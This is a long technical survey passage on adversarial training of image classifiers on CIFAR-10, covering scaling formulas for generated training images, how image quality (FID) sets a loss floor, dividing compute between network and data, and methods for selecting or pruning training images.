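The first term is the loss due to the network's limited size, so a larger network reduces it. The middle term is the loss due to the limited number of images. The last term contains neither N nor D, so it sets a minimum loss that remains however large the network and the dataset become. This minimum rises with FID. Enough poor images can match a small number of good ones, but a large enough set of good images reaches a lower loss than any number of poor ones can.

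The negative value of ζ is less intuitive. It makes the middle term smaller for poor images than for good ones, so there is less to gain from adding more poor images, and their disadvantage comes entirely from the floor.

For a network with 267 million parameters and 100 million images with an FID of 1.82, the three terms are 0.064, 0.107 and 0.567. They add up to a loss of about 0.737, which corresponds to 70.5% accuracy under PGD. The floor accounts for more than three quarters of that loss. Doubling the network's size would add about 0.7 points of accuracy, and doubling the number of images would add about 1.2. Halving the FID to 0.91 would add about 1.6 points, but none of the seven generators came close to that value. The available improvement, from 1.82 to 1.65, would add about 0.3 points.

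### How many poor images equal ten million good ones?

The formula also gives an exchange rate between quantity and quality. Suppose that one network trains on 10 million images with an FID of 1.82, and another of the same size trains on images with an FID of 6.79. The network terms are equal and cancel out. The floors are 0.567 and 0.667, so the worse images start 0.100 behind. The middle term for the better images is

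$$\frac{9.89 \times 2.82^{-0.28}}{10{,}000{,}000^{0.23}} \approx 0.182$$

To match the good images, the middle term for the worse images must fall to 0.082, which takes about 94 million worse images. Once there are about 134 million good images, the middle term for the good images has fallen to 0.100. The middle term for the worse images would then have to be zero, which no finite number of images can achieve.

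These results depend heavily on small differences in the constants. Bartoldson and colleagues left out of the fit any runs in which a network with under 100 million parameters trained on more than 10 million good images, because such small networks could not make full use of so many images. They also published the constants from a fit that included these runs. The table gives the exchange rate for both fits.

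| Images with FID 1.82 | Equivalent number with FID 6.79 | The same, with all runs in the fit |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 23 million | 15 million |
| 10 million | 94 million | 53 million |
| 30 million | 1.9 billion | 580 million |
| 300 million | No number is enough | No number is enough |

In the main fit, one good image is worth about five worse ones when there are 5 million good images, and more than sixty when there are 30 million, so quality matters more as datasets grow. The formula favours the worse set below about 300,000 images, but no evidence supports this prediction because the smallest set in the fit had 5 million.

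### When the images are very poor

The formula fits badly when it has to cover the worst set, with an FID of 35.54. It assumes that more images reduce the middle term by the same proportion at every level of quality, so that six times as many always cut it by a third. With very poor images, the benefit runs out much sooner. Bartoldson and colleagues therefore fitted another formula, with a bottleneck built into the middle term:

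$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \left(\frac{B}{D} + (Q \cdot \mathrm{FID})^{\kappa/\beta}\right)^{\beta} + E + \eta \log(1+\mathrm{FID})$$

Here A = 6.0, B = 7,000, E = 0.52, Q = 0.007, α = 0.24, β = 0.22, κ = 0.6 and η = 0.04. Inside the large brackets, B/D shrinks as the number of images grows, but the FID term stays constant. Once B/D is smaller than the FID term, adding images makes little difference.

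This happens when the two parts are equal, which takes about 310,000 images at an FID of 35.54, 28 million at 6.79 and a billion at 1.82. From that point, adding unlimited images would reduce the middle term by only 14%. All the runs with the worst images were far past this point, while all the runs with an FID of 1.82 were well short of it.

Within the tested range, both formulas predict that 100 million images with an FID of 6.79 will give accuracy within a point of what 10 million images with an FID of 1.82 give. But the formulas differ widely on how many good images it takes before no number of the worse ones can match them. The bottleneck formula puts this limit near 10 million, though its rounded constants allow only a rough estimate, while the other formula puts it at 134 million. The experiments therefore support a ratio of about ten worse images to one good image when there are 10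 million good ones, but they don't show what happens with billions of worse ones.

### Dividing computation between the network and the images

A larger network costs more for every image, so a fixed amount of computation buys either a larger network or more training. Bartoldson and colleagues counted computation in FLOPs, which are single additions or multiplications, and found that

$$\text{FLOPs} \approx 7822\,N D$$

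was accurate to within 1% throughout their training runs. The usual rule for language models has a 6 in place of 7,822. The difference has two causes. A WideResNet applies each parameter at many positions in the image, about 145 on average, with one multiplication and one addition each time. An adversarial training step also takes as much computation as 27 forward passes, compared with three for an ordinary step. The product 145 × 2 × 27 is 7,830.

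With the budget fixed, N times D is fixed too. Substituting this into the three-term formula and setting the derivative to zero gives the condition for the lowest loss:

$$\frac{\alpha A}{N^{\alpha}} = \frac{\beta B'}{D^{\beta}}, \qquad B' = B\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{\zeta}$$

Since α and β are almost equal, the best split of compute makes the loss from limited network size about the same as the loss from the limited number of images. The best network size grows as FLOPs to the power β/(α + β), and the best number of images as FLOPs to the power α/(α + β). Both exponents are close to one half.

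Bartoldson and colleagues also estimated the exponents without this formula. At each level of computation, they took the run with the lowest loss and recorded its network size and number of images. The last two columns of the table show how much each should grow if computation increases tenfold.

| Images | Method | Exponent, network | Exponent, images | Network grows | Images grow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
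| EDM, 5 steps (FID 35.54) | Best observed runs | 0.73 | 0.27 | 5.4 times | 1.9 times |
| PFGM++ (FID 1.76) | Best observed runs | 0.56 | 0.43 | 3.6 times | 2.7 times |
| PFGM++ (FID 1.76) | Three-term formula | 0.48 | 0.52 | 3.0 times | 3.3 times |

With the worst images, most additional computation should go into the network, because more of those images help so little. With good images, the network and dataset should grow at similar rates, much as Hoffmann and colleagues found for language models. The three-term formula can't represent this change because its exponents don't depend on FID. In that formula, worse images shift the balance between network and dataset size only by a constant factor. It puts the best network size at an FID of 6.79 at about 1.8 times that at 1.82, whatever the compute budget.

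Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that a network half the recommended size can reach the same loss with about 10% more training computation and about 2.2 times as many images. This is often worthwhile because the smaller network needs less computation each time someone uses it.

### A smaller network with more training

Every version of the analysis implied that Wang and colleagues' best network, a WRN-70-16 that reached 70.69%, was too large for its budget. It had 267 million parameters and trained on 100 million draws. According to the rule above, a network with 79 million parameters could have about 340 million draws for the same computation:

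$$\frac{267 \text{ million} \times 100 \text{ million}}{79 \text{ million}} \approx 338 \text{ million}$$

Bartoldson and colleagues trained a WRN-82-8 that reached 71.59% accuracy under AutoAttack at ε = 8/255. This was 0.9 points higher than the comparison model, with less than a third of the parameters.

The division of computation probably doesn't explain the whole gain, because the three-term formula predicts a gain of only about 0.4 points from it. The smaller network also trained on images from the three best generators, while the larger one had only EDM images. The smaller network had more unique images too, 300 million according to RobustBench, compared with 50 million for the larger one.

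Another of their networks trained on 300 million generated images, each seen once, and no original images. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was 71.7%, about one percentage point higher than that of Wang and colleagues' WRN-70-16, which trained on both original and generated images.

### The 73.71% record

Bartoldson and colleagues also increased the computation for their most robust network, a WRN-94-16 with 366 million parameters. It reached 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack at ε = 8/255 and 93.68% on unaltered images. Training took about 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOPs, nearly seven times as many as for the 70.69% network. Of the three-point gain over that network, 0.9 points had been available without additional computation.

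The training set contains 300 million unique images, 100 million from each of the three best generators. The reported figure of 500 million samples counts training draws, including repeats. The network went through the EDM images and the discriminator-guided images about one and a half times each, and through the PFGM++ images about twice.

One draw in eight was an original CIFAR-10 image, so the true number of passes over the generated images was slightly lower, about one and a half on average. The network saw each of the 50,000 originals about 1,250 times. No run of the same size shows how the network would have done with 500 million different images, or with fewer than 300 million.

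### A ceiling near 90%

The loss floor in the formula implies a limit on robust accuracy. With an FID of zero, an unlimited network and unlimited images, the loss would be 0.48, which corresponds to about 90% robust accuracy under PGD. The table compares this limit with the one for the best images available at the time and with those from the bottleneck formula.

| Images | Ceiling, three-term formula | Ceiling, bottleneck formula |
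|---|---|---|
| FID 1.65 | 84% | 79% |
| FID 0 | 90% | 87% |

Better images would thus raise the ceiling by six to eight points, which enlarging the network or the dataset could not do. Even with perfect images, progress toward the ceiling would be extremely slow. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that human-level performance, which they also put at about 90%, would take some 10³⁰ FLOPs. That is about 700 million times the computation used for the 73.71% network, and would take 25,000 of the fastest AI chips of 2024 about 3,000 years. By the three-term formula, the best use of that computation would be a network with almost three trillion parameters and about 45 trillion images.

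These figures are extrapolated well beyond the data. All the networks in the fit had losses above 0.7, so a limiting loss of 0.48 assumes that the curve keeps its shape. For 10²⁵ FLOPs and PFGM++ images, a curve fitted directly to the best observed runs, without a floor, predicts a loss of 0.50, or 88% accuracy. The formulas with a floor predict only 79% or 80%.

An FID of zero is also an odd stand-in for perfect images, because real photographs don't reach it. *Information-Theoretic Scaling Laws for Generative Diffusion Training* (2026) gives an FID of 3.92 between two separate sets of 8,192 real CIFAR-10 images. This bias in FID is roughly inversely proportional to the size of the sets. New photographs from the same source would probably score between 0.6 and 1 in sets of 50,000, the size Wang and colleagues used to measure FID. Putting those values into the three-term formula lowers the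 ceiling to 86% or 87%.

### Attacks that change what an image shows

If the perturbation limit always left the correct label unchanged, there would be no obvious reason for a floor. Bartoldson and colleagues suspected that some attacks do change the label. AutoAttack had fooled their best network on 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. They showed the attacked versions of these images to three people and to GPT-4, an OpenAI model that accepts images, and asked for a class and a level of confidence. The three people then classified the unaltered versions too.

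They counted an attacked image as valid if at least two of the four raters recognised the correct class, or if one did with high confidence. Of the 2,629 images, 727 were invalid. In 39% of the invalid images, most raters gave the same wrong answer as the network. An attack on a robust network can apparently turn a horse into something that looks to people like a dog. The other invalid images showed no recognisable object.

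On average, the people classified about 64% of the attacked images correctly. If they had also classified the remaining 7,371 test images correctly, their overall accuracy would be 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling. GPT-4 would have reached 85.31%. Without the 727 invalid images, the network's score rises from 73.71% to 79.49%, and the estimate for people to 96.46%.

The study is too small to confirm the ceiling. All three participants were on the research team and knew that the images had been attacked. Nobody checked whether they could classify the other 7,371 images. They also misclassified more than a tenth of the unaltered versions, so roughly three of the 9.5 points that people lose are not due to the attack.

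The human score also depends on the network under attack, because AutoAttack generated the images to fool that network. Bartoldson and colleagues cite work by Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) in which images designed to fool a robust network misled people more often than images designed to fool an ordinary one. Attacks on an even more robust network might therefore give a lower human score, so the close match with the formula may well be a coincidence.

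Some of the remaining errors on CIFAR-10 are on attacked images that no longer match their official label, and more or better training images are unlikely to remove these errors. Attacks during training can also make a correct label wrong. Bartoldson and colleagues show an image of a horse that looked partly like a dog after the ten attack steps used in training but was still labeled "horse".

### How far the formulas carry

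All of these runs used CIFAR-10, WideResNets and one type of attack. Bartoldson and colleagues say others should test the results on other datasets and on transformers, a different type of network. The constants in particular are unlikely to be the same elsewhere.

A more serious limitation is that the three-term formula reduces quality to one number, FID. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated the effect of FID from only three sets of EDM images, made with seven, ten and twenty sampling steps, after fitting the other constants to the discriminator-guided set. The formula then predicted the losses quite accurately for two other sets, with FIDs of 14.26 and 1.76. But most of the variation in FID came from running the same generator with fewer, larger and therefore less accurate sampling steps. Wrong labels or a lack of variety could do quite different damage even if the FID were the same. In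 Wang and colleagues' earlier experiments, images with an FID of 2.48 gave better results than images with an FID of 1.96, probably because of differences in labels or selection.

Images with a worse FID can even produce more robust networks. *Stylized Synthetic Augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* (2025) describes networks trained only on generated images in the style of TinyImageNet, with some of the images repainted to look like artworks. Repainting every image raised the FID from 17.67 to 39.12, yet the networks trained on those images were the most robust. The paper tested robustness to ordinary image damage, not to attacks, so the result doesn't refute the formulas for adversarial training. But it does show that their FID term describes a particular kind of defect and isn't a general measure of how useful images are.

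### How later work passed 73.71%

RobustBench ranks the 73.71% network first on CIFAR-10. The second-place network is the same WRN-94-16 with an added operation called MeanSparse, which suppresses small variations in the network's internal features. It scores higher under AutoAttack, at 75.28%, but a stronger attack designed for it lowers this to 73.10%.

A vision transformer that is not on the leaderboard has scored higher. This type of network cuts an image into small patches and learns how the patches relate to each other. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports that it reached 74.97% under AutoAttack at ε = 8/255 (74.94% in the detailed results) and 95.76% on unaltered images. It trained on the 50 million images that Wang and colleagues had published, which were a sixth as many unique images as the WRN-94-16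 had, and of slightly lower quality.

The table compares transformers and a WideResNet trained on these same 50 million images.

| Network | Parameters | Epochs | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-70-16 | 267 million | 2,000 | 70.69% |
| ViT-B/2 | 85 million | 2,000 | 71.31% |
| ViT-B/2 | 85 million | 6,000 | 72.52% |
| ViT-L/2 | 302 million | 2,000 | 72.17% |
| ViT-L/2 | 302 million | 10,000 | 74.94% |

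At 2,000 epochs, the smaller transformer was 0.62 points more robust than the WideResNet, with a little over half the computation per image. Wu and colleagues also changed the optimiser, the rule that updates the parameters during training. The transformers could not train properly with the old one. The new optimiser raised a WRN-28-10's robust accuracy only from 67.31% to 67.42%, so it doesn't explain the difference by itself.

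The transformers still depended on generated images. In shorter runs of 1,000 epochs, ViT-B/2's accuracy under 40-step PGD at ε = 8/255 was 56.85% when it trained only on original images and 73.77% when 90% of the images drawn in training were generated.

Architecture only partly explains the new record, because ViT-L/2 gained 2.8 points when Wu and colleagues extended training from 2,000 to 10,000 epochs. The longer run made about 500 million draws, as many as Bartoldson and colleagues' best run, and used each generated image about eight times. The transformer also needs about one and a half times as much computation per image as the WRN-94-16, despite having fewer parameters. Its 1.26-point advantage therefore came from a different architecture and more computation, without more or better images. The gain from longer training also suggests that repeating the same 50 million images remained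 useful after the first few passes, an effect that Bartoldson and colleagues could not measure in runs where nearly every draw was a new image.

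## Can a small, well-chosen subset replace a large set?

The most robust CIFAR-10 networks train on 50 million to 300 million generated images, and many of those images must be nearly interchangeable. A carefully chosen subset might keep most of the benefit with far fewer images. One selection rule, used by Wang and colleagues' confidence filter, keeps images that a classifier labels with high confidence, because their labels are more likely to be right. The opposite rule keeps low-confidence images, because they lie near the boundary between classes and help the network learn where to place that boundary.

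### When each rule should win

*PUMA* (Maroto and Frossard, 2024) compares the two rules on a problem where the true boundary is known. Each example is a list of 200 random numbers, and only the sign of the first number determines its label. A linear classifier has to learn this from the examples. An example's *margin* is its distance from the true boundary, so easy examples have large margins and hard ones have small margins.

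Without attacks, whether to drop easy or hard examples depends on the amount of data. With fewer than about 400 examples, dropping hard examples helps and dropping easy ones doesn't, because the classifier overfits to the few examples near the boundary. With more data, dropping easy examples works much better. Normally the classifier's error halves when the number of examples doubles. When Maroto and Frossard removed most of the easy examples, the error instead fell exponentially as the number of examples grew.

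This result does not hold under attack. An attacker with ε = 0.01 can push any example with a margin below 0.01 across the true boundary, which makes its label wrong. About 0.8% of all examples are that close, but the share rises to about 8% when only the tenth of the examples nearest to the boundary is kept. In the simulation at this ε, dropping easy examples did worse than keeping everything, and the disadvantage grew with the amount of data and the share removed. Dropping hard examples avoids the wrong labels but also removes the most informative examples, and with enough data it was no better than keeping everything. The exponential improvement returned when Maroto and Frossard removed both the easy examples and those with a margin below ε.

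The theory therefore implies that clear images are more useful in a small training set and ambiguous images are more useful in a large one, except for images so close to the boundary that an attack changes what they show.

### Hard images in a small training set

Hard images seem to harm adversarial training on the 50,000 original CIFAR-10 images, which are a small set for this purpose. Dong, Liu and Shang (2021), in *Data Quality Matters For Adversarial Training*, scored each image by the share of training epochs in which a network classified the attacked image correctly. The ranking was similar across architectures and training methods. Images with low scores tend to look ambiguous, but after inspecting them, Dong and colleagues concluded that wrong labels were not the main problem.

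They then removed images, starting with the lowest-scoring, and trained a new ResNet-18 on the rest. They could discard up to 40% of CIFAR-10, 60% of CIFAR-100 or 50% of TinyImageNet while losing less than one point of accuracy under AutoAttack at ε = 8/255. Removing only the very lowest-scoring CIFAR-10 images raised robust accuracy slightly. Removing the same numbers of images at random lowered it quickly. Robust overfitting also disappeared once they had removed about 30% of the low-scoring CIFAR-10 images, which is surprising because a smaller training set usually makes overfitting worse.

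Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, compared removing hard images with removing easy ones. They ranked the images by how often a network misclassified them during training. The table shows results for a WRN-28-10 at ε = 8/255 under Adaptive Auto Attack, a strong attack that sets its own starting points.

| Training images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
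|---|---|---|
| All 50,000 | 87.19% | 51.80% |
| Without the 10,000 easiest | 87.27% | 49.71% |
| Without the 10,000 hardest | 84.70% | 53.36% |

Removing the hardest fifth of the images raised robust accuracy by 1.56 points and lowered clean accuracy by 2.49 points. The hard images are evidently useful, but mostly for classifying unaltered inputs.

Lee and colleagues also trained networks on only 10,000 images. After ordinary training, the hardest 10,000 were almost as good as the easiest, with clean accuracies of 77.60% and 78.46%. After adversarial training, the easiest 10,000 gave 39.56% robust accuracy and the hardest gave 8.68%, which is worse than random guessing among ten classes.

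Lee and colleagues attribute their result to memorisation. Under attack, a network trained on all the images could correctly classify nearly all of the 5,000 hardest ones, but a network trained without those 5,000 got almost none of them right. This gap is partly due to how the images were selected, since Lee and colleagues chose them for being hard to classify. Still, robust accuracy on test images began to fall at the point in training when the network began to fit the hard images.

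Removing up to about 20% of CIFAR-10 raised robust accuracy, but removing more lowered it again, and the best share to remove depended on ε. Lee and colleagues got better results by keeping every image and softening the labels of the hard ones. Their training target gives the labelled class a probability below 100% and divides the rest among the other classes, which get more for harder images. This raised robust accuracy from 51.80% to 54.03% and left clean accuracy almost unchanged at 87.13%.

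The same change added 1.11 points to TRADES when the network trained on CIFAR-10 alone, but only 0.55 points to the method of Carmon and colleagues, which uses 500,000 extra images. The smaller gain is consistent with hard images doing less damage in a larger set, where the network sees each of them less often.

### Both rules on a million generated images

Maroto and Frossard also tested the two rules in the large-set setting. They added a million EDM images to CIFAR-10 and trained a ResNet-18 with the recipe of Wang and colleagues. Because the true class boundaries are unknown, they used an adversarially trained network to estimate how difficult each image was. The easy group is the 22% of images that this network misclassified in fewer than 2% of epochs, and the hard group is the 12% that it never classified correctly. Robust accuracy in the table is measured under Carlini and Wagner's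 gradient-based (C&W) attack at ε = 8/255.

| Images removed | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.87% | 58.57% |
| Random 22% | 87.64% | 58.27% |
| Easiest 22% | 88.87% | 57.40% |
| Hardest 12% | 86.05% | 58.40% |
| Easiest 22% and hardest 12% | 87.13% | 58.39% |

Neither rule made the network more robust. Dropping the easiest images lowered robust accuracy by 0.87 points compared with dropping the same number at random. Dropping the hardest images helped for the first 100 to 150 epochs, when the network had seen few images, but by the end of training it was worse than random removal, and removing a larger share widened the gap. This reversal within a single run fits the theory well. Removing both groups, which had worked well in the simulation, did about as well as random removal. Maroto and Frossard think the hard group contained many useful images along with the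 harmful ones.

Their own method, PUMA, therefore keeps the hard images and attacks them less. It uses the DeepFool attack to estimate each image's margin, the smallest change that alters the network's answer. If the margin is smaller than ε, the training attack stops at the margin. If the network already misclassifies the image, PUMA moves it toward its label instead of away from it. PUMA also removes the images with the largest margins.

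In one set of runs, using weaker attacks alone gave 89.91% clean accuracy and 58.18% robust accuracy. Also removing a fifth of the images gave 90.65% and 58.42%, but the difference in robust accuracy is within the variation between runs. With a better network for estimating margins, PUMA reached 91.37% and 58.53%. That is 3.5 points more clean accuracy than with no pruning, and practically the same robustness, from about four fifths of the images. Most of the improvement comes from the weaker attacks, though, and randomly removing 22% of the images had lowered robustness by only 0.3 points.

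### Choosing images between clusters

Much smaller subsets are a harder test. Ghosh, Xu and Zhang (2025), in *Efficient Semi-Supervised Adversarial Training via Latent Clustering-Based Data Reduction*, kept between 1% and 20% of the extra images and favoured those near a boundary. Their best method has five steps:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on the labelled images. This classifier also gives every extra image its pseudo-label.
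2. Pass each extra image through the classifier and record the values in the last layer before the output. These *latent features* describe the image in terms of what the classifier has learned, so images of similar objects have similar features.
3. Group the features with k-means, an algorithm that places k centres so that the total squared distance from each image to its nearest centre is as small as possible.
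4. For each image, compute the gap between its distances to the nearest centre, d₁, and the second nearest, d₂:

$$\Delta d = d_2 - d_1$$

5. Fill a share β of the subset with the images that have the smallest gaps, and draw the rest at random from the remaining images.

An image with a gap near zero lies about halfway between two clusters. If the clusters correspond roughly to classes, the image is also near the boundary between two classes. The method finds such images without running adversarial attacks, so it is practical for large sets.

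Ghosh and colleagues applied it to a million DDPM images for each of two datasets. They trained a WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031 (about 8/255) and a WRN-16-8 on SVHN at ε = 0.015 (about 4/255). The table shows accuracy under AutoAttack.

| Extra images used | CIFAR-10, random | CIFAR-10, chosen | SVHN, random | SVHN, chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.2% | – | 68.3% | – |
| 1% | 49.6% | 52.5% | 70.5% | 72.6% |
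| 10% | 52.6% | 55.8% | 72.4% | 74.8% |
| 20% | 54.2% | 57.2% | 74.0% | 75.3% |
| All | 58.4% | – | 75.2% | – |

On CIFAR-10, the full set of one million extra images added 9.2 points. A random 20% of them added 5.0 points (54% of the full gain), and a chosen 20% added 8.0 (87%). A chosen 10% achieved 72% of the gain, more than the random 20%. Results were similar with the 500,000 real images that Carmon and colleagues had selected, where a random 20% achieved 53% of the gain and a chosen 20% achieved 91%.

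On SVHN, a well-chosen 10% of the extra images kept 94% of the gain, and a well-chosen 20% matched the full set. But a random 10% also kept 59% of the gain, compared with 37% on CIFAR-10. The results on the two datasets therefore differ partly because classifying house numbers takes fewer extra images, however they are chosen.

Two simpler ways of finding images near the boundary did less well. With 20% of the CIFAR-10 set, picking the images the classifier was least confident about gave 55.0%, less than a point above random choice. Replacing k-means with a mixture of normal distributions gave 55.8%. Ghosh and colleagues plotted the selected images and found that the low-confidence ones were often scattered outliers. The mixture model selected from a broader region that followed the boundary less closely.

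The share of the improvement that a subset keeps depends on the accuracy without extra images and the accuracy with the full set, and both could be higher. Gowal and colleagues' WRN-28-10 reached 54.44% without any extra images, slightly more than Ghosh and colleagues' network reached with a random 200,000. Better training on the original images would leave less for any subset to add. Ghosh and colleagues also cut the learning rate to a hundredth of its initial value by epoch 90, although training on the full set needed up to 400 epochs. Lowering the rate gradually raised the full set's accuracy from 58.4% to 59.9%. If the chosen 20% gained nothing from the gradual schedule, it would keep 75% of the improvement rather than 87%.

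The advantage of a chosen subset also depends on network size. With 20% of the real images, the chosen subset beat the random one by 3.2 points under PGD for the WRN-28-10, but by only 0.9 for a ResNet-18. A small network may lack the capacity to use the extra detail near the boundary.

Ghosh and colleagues also tried detecting COVID-19 in chest X-rays. Robust accuracy under PGD at ε = 0.1 was 56% with a chosen 10% of the extra images, 53% with a random 10%, and 58% with all of them. The test set contains only about 170 images, so the three-point gap between the chosen and random subsets is about five X-rays.

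### Why boundary images alone are not enough

Most of the images in the selected CIFAR-10 subset are random. The best value of β was 0.4, so the subset of 200,000 contained 80,000 images near the boundary and 120,000 random ones. A purely random subset would have included about 16,000 of those same 80,000, so the method makes them about five times as common while keeping many ordinary images.

Robust accuracy fell with a larger β. Ghosh and colleagues attribute this to the network overfitting when it sees too few images far from the boundary. On SVHN, where they chose 10% of 531,000 real images, the best β was 0.6. They conclude that a larger set of extra images needs a smaller share from near the boundary.

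Other results suggest further reasons. Gowal and colleagues argued that a network of limited capacity needs each kind of image about as often as it occurs in reality, and most test images are typical members of their class. Images near the boundary are also the ones that a training attack can turn into another class. Lee and colleagues' 8.68% comes from the extreme case, in which adversarial training uses only hard images.

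Pseudo-labels should also be least reliable near the decision boundary, but this seems to have mattered little, at least on SVHN. When Ghosh and colleagues replaced the pseudo-labels of a chosen 10% of the examples with true labels, accuracy under PGD was 86.3% with both sets of labels.

The mixture also helps reconcile their results with those of Maroto and Frossard, who found that dropping easy images made a network less robust. Ghosh and colleagues kept some easy images. They also compared subsets small enough that a random choice loses several points, which leaves room for a better choice to help. Maroto and Frossard kept 78% of their images, and a random choice of that size lost almost nothing. The two groups also defined difficulty differently, one by distances in an ordinary classifier's features and the other by the mistakes of an adversarially trained network. Nobody has compared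 these definitions on the same images, so it isn't clear how much of the disagreement comes from this difference.

### Choosing afresh during training

All the methods so far choose images once, before the final training run. Coreset methods choose again as the network changes. A *coreset* is a small weighted subset that can stand in for a whole dataset in some calculation. In training, the calculation is the gradient, the direction in which to adjust the network's parameters. Dolatabadi, Erfani and Leckie (2022), in *Adversarial Coreset Selection for Efficient Robust Training*, look for a subset C and weights w that make the following error small:

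$$\left\| \sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla_\theta L(\theta, x_i + \delta_i, y_i) - \sum_{j \in C} w_j \nabla_\theta L(\theta, x_j + \delta_j, y_j) \right\|$$

The first sum runs over all n training images and the second over the subset. Each δ is the worst permitted change to its image. Dolatabadi and colleagues' convergence bound contains this error and a second term that no choice of subset can reduce. Training on a subset with a small error therefore gets almost as close to a good solution as training on the full set would.

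Choosing a subset for robust training is harder because one has to attack the images before comparing their gradients. This follows from Danskin's theorem, which shows that the gradient of a worst-case loss is the ordinary gradient computed at the worst case. *$\ell_\infty$-Robustness and Beyond* (2021) had already extended coresets from ordinary training to several kinds of robust training in this way. Attacking the whole dataset at every step to choose a subset would not reduce computation, so the method chooses a new subset only at intervals. Ghosh and colleagues consider even that infeasible once the training set includes a very large number of extra images.

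### Attacking only some of the images

Another way to save computation is to train on every image but attack only some of them. In 2024, Losch and colleagues ranked images by an ordinary classifier's uncertainty and attacked only the most uncertain ones, or all the images of selected classes. *Do we need entire training data for adversarial training?* (2023) describes a similar approach, which runs a simple attack on every training image and then uses adversarial training only for the images that proved vulnerable. It reports comparable robustness with training 2 to 3.5 times as fast.

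Ye, Wang and Bhandare (2025), in *Scaling Adversarial Training via Data Selection*, choose a quarter of each batch to attack during training. Images are most likely to be chosen when the network's score for the correct class is close to its highest score for any other class. In their experiment on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 at ε = 8/255, accuracy under 40-step PGD was 40.25% with this rule, 38.02% when they attacked every image and 30.23% when they attacked a random quarter.

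Ye and colleagues describe the time saving as nearly twofold, but the measured time fell from 255.62 minutes to 198.53, a saving of about 22%. Attacking only a quarter of the images should in principle save more. Ordinary adversarial training with ten attack steps takes 23 forward passes per image. Their method takes 3 for every image and another 23 for a quarter of them, or about 9 on average, which would save roughly 60%.

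Asante, Tetteh and colleagues (2026), in *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection*, did not reproduce the gain in robustness when they ran the same rule on CIFAR-10 with a similar network. When they attacked 20% of each batch, accuracy under 50 steps of PGD at ε = 8/255 was 31.92% with images chosen by the rule and 31.95% with images chosen at random. Attacking every image gave 36.09%. The rule took 100 minutes in their tests, compared with 19 for attacking every image, a difference that may reflect how they programmed it.

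Asante and colleagues argue that a network can be confident about an image and still change its answer abruptly on a very similar one. Their own rule compares the network's outputs on each image and on an altered copy, flipped, cropped or partly erased. They divide the change in output by the change in pixels and attack the images with the largest ratios. Attacking 20% of each batch gave 38.49% and saved 14% of the training time.

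Both groups' networks were much less robust than others of the same size. Rice and colleagues' ResNet-18 reached 53.1% under PGD with early stopping, about 15 points more than either group's full adversarial training run. A rule that improves a poorly trained network may not improve a well-trained one. Neither group reports results under AutoAttack for these networks, although Ye and colleagues list it among their tests.

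### Gains that depend on the attack

The lack of AutoAttack results matters because an earlier method that favoured boundary images looked much better under PGD than it was. In *Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2020) introduced GAIRAT, which keeps every image but gives those near the boundary more weight in the loss. They reasoned that images far from the boundary are already safe and that a network should not use its limited capacity on them. GAIRAT improved accuracy under PGD considerably, but much of the improvement disappeared when *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2021) tested it with stronger attacks.

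Dong and colleagues' experiments suggest a reason. The difference between accuracy under ten steps of PGD and accuracy under AutoAttack shrank when they removed low-scoring images from the training set, but stayed largely unchanged when they removed random images. They suspect that hard images from different classes lie so close together that a network has to bend its boundary sharply between them. This makes the loss too irregular for PGD to follow well, but the network is no safer against a better attack. Any rule that concentrates on such images could have this effect.

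On CIFAR-10, with 20% of the generated images, Ghosh and colleagues' chosen subset beat the random one by 3.0 points under both PGD and the stronger AutoAttack. On SVHN, with 10% of the real images, the advantage fell from 4.3 points under PGD to 2.2 under AutoAttack, so about half of the apparent benefit depended on the weaker test.

### Larger pools

Ghosh and colleagues selected from at most a million images. Maroto and Frossard went up to ten million and found that robustness dropped sharply once they removed too many easy images. The share they could remove before this drop was about the same whether they had added 200,000, one million or ten million images. They attribute this to errors in their margin estimates, which more images don't correct.

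No published study seems to have tested selection from 50 million or more images, the amount used to train the most robust networks. In Wang and colleagues' 1,600-epoch runs, training on five million unfiltered images instead of 50 million lowered accuracy under AutoAttack by only 0.83 points. Choosing the five million more carefully could recover at most that much, unless the chosen images worked better than the whole pool. The possible gain is probably larger for bigger networks, longer runs and subsets much smaller than a tenth of the pool.

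## How should a fixed compute budget be divided between generating, selecting and training?

Selecting images takes computing time, and so does generating the images that the selection rejects. For a classifier trained partly on generated images, the total cost is roughly

$$C = F + M\,(k\,g + q) + D\,a$$

F is the one-off compute for training or tuning the generator, which is zero for a downloaded model used unchanged. M is the number of images generated, k is the number of sampling steps per image, g is the compute per step, and q is the compute for scoring one image. D is the number of training draws, and a is the compute per draw in adversarial training, including the attack.

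The middle term grows with the number of unique images, including those that selection discards. Keeping a fifth of the images means generating and scoring five for every one kept. The last term depends only on the number of draws, so five million draws take the same compute whether they come from 200,000 images or five million.

### What one experiment cost

Ghosh and colleagues timed each stage on a single A100 GPU, using CIFAR-10, a WRN-28-10 and images from a DDPM. Besides selecting images, they tested a generator they had tuned to produce images near the class boundaries directly. Times in the table are in hours, and robust accuracy is at ε = 0.031 (about 8/255). Runs with generated images lasted 100 epochs of 50,000 draws unless the table gives another number.

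| Generated images | Tuning | Generation | Selection | Training | Total | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 10.7 | 10.7 | 55.4% | 49.2% |
| 200,000, random | – | 0.8 | – | 14.2 | 15.0 | 57.2% | 54.2% |
| 200,000, tuned generator | 0.4 | 0.8 | – | 14.5 | 15.7 | 60.3% | 57.4% |
| 1 million | – | 3.9 | – | 14.2 | 18.1 | 58.5% | 55.9% |
| 200,000 chosen from 1 million | – | 3.9 | 1.0 | 14.2 | 19.1 | 60.2% | 57.2% |
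| 1 million, 400 epochs | – | 3.9 | – | 57.1 | 61.0 | 61.8% | 58.4% |

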